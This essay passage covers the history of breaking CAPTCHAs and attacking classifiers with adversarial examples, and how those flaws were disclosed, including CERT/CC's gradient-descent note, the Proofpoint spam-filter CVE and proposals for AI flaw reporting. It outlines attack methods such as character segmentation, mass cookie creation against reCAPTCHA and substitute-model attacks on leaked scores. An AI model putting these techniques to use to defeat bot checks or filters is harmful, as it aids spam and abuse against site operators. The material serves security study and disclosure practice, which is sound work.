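Both ideas avoid one weakness of adversarial noise, which is that an attacker may be able to remove it. An attacker who reduced the noisy digits to black and white recovered the original digits. A Mooney image is already black and white, and the difficulty lies in the picture itself, so there is no cleaner version to recover.

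Illusion CAPTCHAs are still vulnerable to models retrained to solve them. An attacker can collect illusions from the challenges, pay people to label them, and train a model on the results. Golle broke Asirra by training on labelled photographs, and training on worked examples has since made an open vision-language model much better at other puzzles. Testing an illusion CAPTCHA against models that have never trained on illusions therefore gives little indication of how long it would last.

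## How the flaws were disclosed and how their study changed

Someone who breaks a CAPTCHA can report the flaw privately to the company that runs it, allow time for a fix and then publish. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial examples in 2013 without a comparable company to tell first, because the examples fooled every network they tried and no one company was responsible for deep networks in general.

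Security organisations later tried to extend disclosure to classifiers, with limited success. Researchers studying adversarial examples also became more explicit about what kind of attacker their results applied to.

### Microsoft and Yahoo

In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad, two computer scientists at Newcastle University, broke the text CAPTCHA that protected Hotmail, MSN and Windows Live. Its designers at Microsoft had established the principle that a text CAPTCHA should prevent programs from separating the characters. In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, Yan and El Ahmad (2008) report that their program separated them correctly more than 90% of the time, in about 80 milliseconds. They estimated that, with standard character recognition added, it would solve over 60% of challenges, compared with Microsoft's goal of 0.01%.

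The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft in September 2007 and, at the company's request, kept the paper confidential until 10 April 2008. They did not release their program even after that date. Microsoft thanked them and asked to name them on a new web page crediting people who report flaws responsibly.

In February 2008, while the paper was still confidential, The Register reported a surge of spam from Windows Live accounts and a bot that passed the CAPTCHA 30% to 35% of the time. The bot sent each challenge to a remote server, and Yan and El Ahmad could not tell whether software or low-paid workers answered it there. Confidentiality kept the paper's method from attackers, but they evidently had another way to pass the CAPTCHA.

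A variant of the attack also worked on the CAPTCHA that Yahoo used until 5 March 2008. By 10 April the two researchers had also broken its replacement and sent Yahoo their unpublished paper. They called this "free consultancy", and expected CAPTCHAs to improve through repeated attacks and repairs, as encryption had.

Microsoft officials told eWEEK, in *Microsoft's CAPTCHA Takes Another Blow as Hackers Look to Abuse Hotmail*, that they were investing in a CAPTCHA that would be easier for people and harder for programs. It is unclear whether the improvements drew on the Newcastle report. The article also describes another bot that registered accounts in bulk, and cites an estimate that webmail accounts sent 25% of all spam in September 2008.

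### NuCaptcha

NuCaptcha showed visitors a short video of text moving across the screen and asked them to type the last word. Bursztein (2012), in *How we broke the nucaptcha video scheme*, reports a 90% success rate in breaking it. The movement was the test's main difference from an ordinary text CAPTCHA, but it also gave a program about 50 slightly different views of the same word. Letters that touched in one frame might be apart in another, and points that moved together probably belonged to the same letter.

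NuCaptcha therefore had a dilemma, since removing the movement would leave it with an ordinary text CAPTCHA. Bursztein proposed filling the video with moving decoys that a program could not distinguish from the real word. His program had found the word by the shape of the box around it and by its unusual number of corners and edges, so the decoys would need to share both features.

He had known how to break the scheme since December 2010, but did not tell the company until 21 November 2011. Finding an explanation and a remedy had taken longer than developing the attack. He and the company discussed the problem until mid-December, and on 7 February 2012 he sent the company a draft of his post so that he could publish the company's reply with it.

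NuCaptcha replied that Bursztein had not tested its harder version, which had more distortion and more crowded letters. It also proposed changing the letters from one frame to the next. Bursztein doubted that this would help much, because adding noise had failed to protect cryptographic devices from attackers who measure their power use, but he reserved judgement until he could try it. According to The Stanford Daily's *Researchers crack video Captcha security system*, the company planned to develop several responses and deploy them to individual users as needed. A team at the University of North Carolina (UNC) tested another of the company's ideas, varying the font, by using ten different fonts.

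Bursztein published the principle of his attack before any journal or conference had accepted a paper on it. He justified this by pointing out that companies were designing CAPTCHAs from published research, and that open review had worked better than secrecy in cryptography. His argument is reasonable for companies still choosing a design, but less reassuring for websites already using a vulnerable one.

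### What Google changed in reCAPTCHA

In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues reported flaws to Google in both the picture puzzles and the risk scoring. A visitor whose tracking cookie had almost no browsing history could still get the one-click checkbox instead of a puzzle, and nothing stopped one computer from creating more than 63,000 such cookies a day. With these cookies, the researchers' program passed between 52,000 and 60,000 checkbox tests a day from a single IP address.

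Google changed the risk scoring to block this. It also stopped accepting nearly correct answers to the picture puzzles and removed the sample picture that had helped the program. The researchers also told Facebook, but had not heard of any changes there when they published.

This is the clearest documented case of a report leading an operator to change a CAPTCHA, although the changes solved only part of the problem. Google could correct its treatment of empty cookies, but it had no control over how well programs recognised photographs. Sivakorn and colleagues therefore offered their advice on the puzzles as a way to make attacks less accurate and more expensive until the puzzles could be replaced.

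One of the researchers' suggestions was to draw a grid in a contrasting colour over each picture. In a trial on 100 challenges, this cut the program's success rate to 16% with Clarifai's labels and 13% with Caffe's. It did not work on pictures of animals, because the software identified the grid as a cage. They also expected attackers to learn to remove the grid.

### Vicarious announces a solver and withholds the method

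In October 2013, the Californian start-up Vicarious announced that its software could read text CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with success rates of up to 90%. The company published a video but no paper, and said that such tests could no longer tell people from machines (Vicarious, 2013).

Luis von Ahn, co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had received as many as 50 claims of this kind in ten years, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, thought the result was probably a good advance but "would need to know more". Yann LeCun of New York University pointed out that other groups published their results and used shared benchmarks so that people could compare them. The announcement quoted warm praise from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who sat on the company's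 board and whose investment firm had helped to fund it.

Co-founder Dileep George said the company stayed silent because publishing papers would make it think only a year ahead, when it wanted to think much further ahead. His co-founder Scott Phoenix added that they did not want to give spammers ideas.

*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, published in *Science* in October 2017, describes software that separates and identifies characters in one process, without rules written for a particular CAPTCHA. The software learns what the outline and interior of each letter look like, then tries to explain the whole picture as an arrangement of letters, some partly hidden behind others. On a test of reading text in photographs, it did better than deep networks with one three-hundredth as much training data.

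The solve rates were lower than the 2013 announcement had suggested. WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) reports 66.6% for reCAPTCHA, 64.4% for BotDetect, 57.4% for Yahoo and 57.1% for PayPal, all far above the 1% at which researchers usually count a text CAPTCHA as broken. These rates don't necessarily contradict the earlier claim of "up to 90%", which describes the best case and may have come from different tests. However, nobody outside the company could check that claim for four years.

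In The World's *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online* (2017), Phoenix said that the team had waited so that companies could update their tests. By then, many had switched to checkboxes and photographs. It is doubtful that the delay helped them much, because Goodfellow and colleagues described Google's reader later in 2013, and Bursztein and colleagues presented their general solver in 2014. The general solver also weakens George's claim, reported by WGBH, that earlier attempts had only exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA.

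### Adversarial examples, published with the code

Yan and El Ahmad withheld their program because of the "sensitive nature" of the research. Researchers who worked on adversarial examples generally shared their tools. Nguyen and colleagues released the code behind their fooling images. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Goodfellow, Papernot and four co-authors encouraged readers to try breaking their own models with cleverhans, a free library of attacks.

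The difference makes sense because a program that solves Hotmail's CAPTCHA is useful mainly to people who want a lot of Hotmail accounts, while an attack library works on any model its user can load, including models that developers are about to put into service. Attackers can also use the library on a substitute model, but without it, developers would have to invent the attacks before testing against them.

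OpenAI's post justifies the research on grounds of AI safety, not the security of CAPTCHAs or websites. It presents adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on straight away, because even simple models were already behaving in ways their designers did not intend.

This openness looked odd to people who handle software flaws for a living. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) calls it a "zero notification paradigm", in which researchers publish an attack without warning anyone who develops or uses the algorithm. Its four authors worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of security flaws between the people who find them and the companies affected. They cite a widely followed tracker that listed over 1,900 papers on adversarial machine learning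 published since 2014. Some security researchers also publish ordinary software flaws without warning, but most of their colleagues disapprove. Spring and colleagues thought the two fields' customs were almost certain to clash once somebody published a serious attack on a widely used product.

Researchers who find an attack on one company's classifier can tell the company, which can then change its own service, even if other companies' models have the same weakness. Google researchers who found a flaw in ChatGPT in 2023 told OpenAI and waited the customary 90 days before publishing.

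### No owner, no patch and no clear line

The usual system for handling software flaws depends on a numbered list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A CVE number normally identifies a mistake in particular versions of a product. Scanning tools look for those versions, and US government bodies that have to fix "known" flaws generally take "known" to mean that a flaw has a CVE number.

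Flaws can also occur at other levels. An administrator may set up a sound program badly, or a communication standard may be insecure, so that every product following it has the same flaw. At the most general level, the flaw is in an algorithm. Spring and colleagues compare adversarial examples with the weaknesses of MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files, which has had a CVE number for years. MD5 has a written specification and a standards body responsible for it, but nobody maintains gradient descent, the procedure used since the 1980s to adjust neural networks' parameters in training. Companies also rarely reveal which algorithms their products contain, so there is no list of people to warn.

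Flaws in models can also be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary code. A programmer can fix a missing check in a piece of code by adding it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that repairing a model may mean retraining it, redesigning it or changing its intended use. Many models run on the provider's computers, where the provider can change them at any time without telling users. The person who reported a flaw may then be unable to reproduce it or show that it ever existed.

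It is also hard to say what counts as a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report of one missed email is almost useless to the developer, and that even thousands may lead only to an update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. By the same reasoning, a website should worry more about a method that gets any pornographic picture past its filter than about ten pictures the filter happened to miss.

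People who collect the examples can also mislead, deliberately or not. Someone who submits 100 photographs that a filter wrongly blocked may have searched through a million to find them. Because the examples alone don't show how often the filter fails, the developer may also reject a valid complaint by insisting that the errors are within the normal rate, and outsiders will have trouble telling who is right.

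### CERT/CC's note on gradient descent

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163 on models trained by gradient descent. It warns that an attacker who can influence what a model has to classify can force it to give wrong answers. This took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware. The note gives three examples: speech recognition that transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice, face recognition misled by printed spectacles, and a Tesla that changes lanes because of stickers on the road. It does not mention CAPTCHAs or image filters.

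A CERT/CC note would normally list the affected companies and when each was told of the flaw. In this one, CERT/CC explains that no vendors had been notified because the note describes a general problem. It states that it knows of no specific practical solution, but recommends adversarial training, testing with cleverhans and two similar libraries, and other safeguards around the model.

The formal definition in the note is a little too strong. Taken literally, it implies that an attacker can change a label with an arbitrarily small change to the input. A network's scores normally change gradually, so a small enough change leaves most labels as they are. The experiments of Szegedy and colleagues support the weaker claim that the necessary change is often too small for people to notice.

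Three of the note's four authors also worked on the paper by Spring and colleagues, which examines whether a flaw like this should get a CVE number. Under the CVE rules, a flaw may count as a vulnerability if it breaks a product's security policy, and a limit on false negatives could be such a policy. The rules require a separate number for each product that uses an algorithm insecurely when a secure way to use it exists, and a single number for all of them when none does. Nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules allowed one number for the whole problem.

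Even so, several people at CERT/CC thought the number would be a mistake, partly because nobody owns the algorithm. They preferred to treat adversarial examples as a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", and a flaw in a particular product as an instance of that category. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list, already listed such a category, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that do not handle adversarial changes adequately.

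A number might also have had no practical effect. Scanners recognise a program by its version, and no scanner could detect which algorithm had trained the model inside a product. Spring and colleagues thought a number might be assigned but never matched to a system in use. They still saw some value in assigning one, because it would give researchers and the people who run computer systems a reason to talk to each other.

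### A spam filter that leaked its scores

Eleven days after CERT/CC's note, a flaw in one company's classifier did get a CVE number. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter that wrote its spam scores into email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter's model and use the copy to work out which emails would get favourable scores. Researchers had presented the attack, which they called Proof Pudding, at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

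This is the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, used against a commercial product. Lipton's hypothetical spammer learned only whether a message got through. The attacker here sees a numerical score, which is far more informative because it also shows how close a rejected message came to getting through.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the flaw affected every version of the product but argues that it mattered little. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy of the filter would soon be out of date. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient. The leaked scores were intermediate results that the filter did not use directly to block spam. Outsiders could see them mainly when a misconfigured mail server returned undeliverable messages to the sender. Proofpoint told customers how to prevent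 that or remove the scores from the headers.

Proofpoint was judging its own product, but these points are specific, and an attacker would have had to deal with each of them. The company could not make its model immune to carefully worded emails, so its remedy was to help customers stop revealing scores.

CVSS is a standard scale from 0 to 10 for rating how severe a flaw is. Spring and colleagues tried using it to rate the gradient descent problem, assuming a reasonable worst case in which a misled car crashes. The table compares their trial rating with Proofpoint's rating of its own flaw.

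| Question | Gradient descent (Spring and colleagues) | Spam filter (Proofpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone attack over a network? | Yes | Yes |
| How difficult is the attack? | Low difficulty | High difficulty |
| Does it affect other parts of the system? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | Low |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| Loss of availability | High | None |
| Score | 10.0 | 3.7 |

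Spring and colleagues thought that 10.0 was probably unreasonable and blamed the scale, which asks for a worst case even though people use the same algorithm to sort holiday photographs and to steer cars. (The published note has no real score, only a zero with every component left blank.)

Proofpoint's score of 3.7 also depends on a debatable choice. The company counted the flaw as a small leak of information and recorded no loss of integrity. But Spring and colleagues treat misclassification as a loss of integrity, and the stated purpose of the attack was to make the filter misjudge emails. A company that sees the leak as the flaw and the misjudged emails as ordinary errors will give the flaw a low score.

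Cattell and colleagues describe this as the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine learning model. They contrast it with a flaw in a malware detector from the company Cylance, where researchers found a way to disguise malicious files. The Cylance flaw received a CERT note but no CVE number, and this difference seems hard to explain by how serious the two flaws were.

### Catalogues and flaw reports

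The Proofpoint case is also listed in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, took the case from ATLAS and filed it under adversarial examples. Developers can use such catalogues to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but Cattell and colleagues point out that the catalogues do not coordinate disclosure or give the company concerned a formal way to reply.

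Their own proposal addresses the difficulty of telling a flaw from an expected error. A developer would publish a document stating what the model is for, how accurate it should be and which weaknesses the developer does not plan to fix. Any unexpected behaviour outside this description would count as a flaw. For example, the developer of a malware detector might promise large customers a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1.

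A person who finds a flaw would submit inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how these contradict the document. The developer would check whether the examples support the complaint and whether the document covers it, and might answer that the examples are a biased sample. If the developer rejected the report, the person could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data that the developer would not show to an outsider. Software would periodically rerun accepted examples, because an old flaw might return in a later version of the model.

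This handles one-off errors quite well, but it gives the developer a lot of control. One of the paper's sample exclusions covers adversarial examples in an image model and warns against using the model for sensitive purposes. A company that sold an image filter on those terms would never have to accept a report of an adversarial example. The paper's partial solution is to widen the document over time, so that flaws in a particular use become reportable once enough customers use the model that way. The paper also notes that researchers tend to treat adversarial examples as low priority, because JPEG compression or blurring defeats many of them and attackers usually have easier methods.

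Longpre and colleagues took up the same problem for general-purpose AI in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared system for sending reports to every company a flaw might affect. Shared reporting is especially useful for adversarial examples, because an image that misleads one company's model often misleads another's, and a report to only one company leaves the others exposed.

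### Saying what the attacker knows

The claim that a classifier resists 95% of attacks means little without a description of the attacks. Biggio and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge in 2013, and later surveys made such distinctions common in the field. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's review of ten years of research, and other surveys distinguish attackers who can tamper with the training data from those who can only alter the inputs to a finished model. They also distinguish attackers with full access to the model from those who can only send it inputs and see its answers.

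A threat model describes the attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims. It makes results comparable and exposes defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance.

OpenAI points out that hiding a model's scores or gradient gives an attacker fewer clues, but that every picture that fooled the model before still fools it. Defensive distillation is an example of this kind of defense, and Papernot and colleagues got past it with a substitute model.

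The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. In 2017 OpenAI reported that every defence it had tested failed this test, because each blocked one kind of attack and left another open. Only adversarial training and defensive distillation had helped significantly, and a more powerful attacker could break both. By 2020 CERT/CC was also warning the public that cleaning the input or hiding the gradient does not work against an attacker who knows about it.

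CAPTCHA researchers had begun with a similar rule. In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows everything about a test except its random choices. The rules are probably similar because both groups drew on cryptography. Spring and colleagues observe that researchers who study adversarial examples use "threat model" much as mathematical cryptographers do, to mean a set of assumptions, while people who defend computer systems use it to mean a finding about what attackers can do or have done. These researchers and defenders may therefore misunderstand each other without noticing.

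### Whether anyone would attack like that

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that a precise threat model may still not describe any real attacker. Most papers limited the attacker to changes too small to see, and many presented this as a security problem without naming a situation in which an attacker would face that limit. Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had helped make small changes the standard test, was a co-author.

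Spring and colleagues repeated the criticism two years later from a computer security perspective. Computer permissions usually allow either any change to a file or none. An attacker who can alter a picture at all can therefore generally alter it as much as they like, and has little apparent reason to stop at a few brightness steps. The disguised advertisements that Yuan and colleagues had collected from Chinese social media in 2018 support this, since they contained stickers and heavy noise.

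Spring and colleagues give two good replies. Small changes are simple enough to analyse mathematically, unlike many realistic ones. Small changes also reveal something basic about how networks work, whether or not criminals use them. Neither reply shows that websites are in danger, but a researcher who wants to understand networks does not need to show that.

Other researchers responded by looking for more realistic attacks, such as stickers that still fool a classifier when photographed. Spring and colleagues considered this the more useful direction for security, but only a minority of the field had taken it up by 2020. Small changes can also be realistic when a real constraint, rather than the researcher's convenience, limits their size, as it does for the advertisers in the ad blocker study by Tramèr and colleagues.
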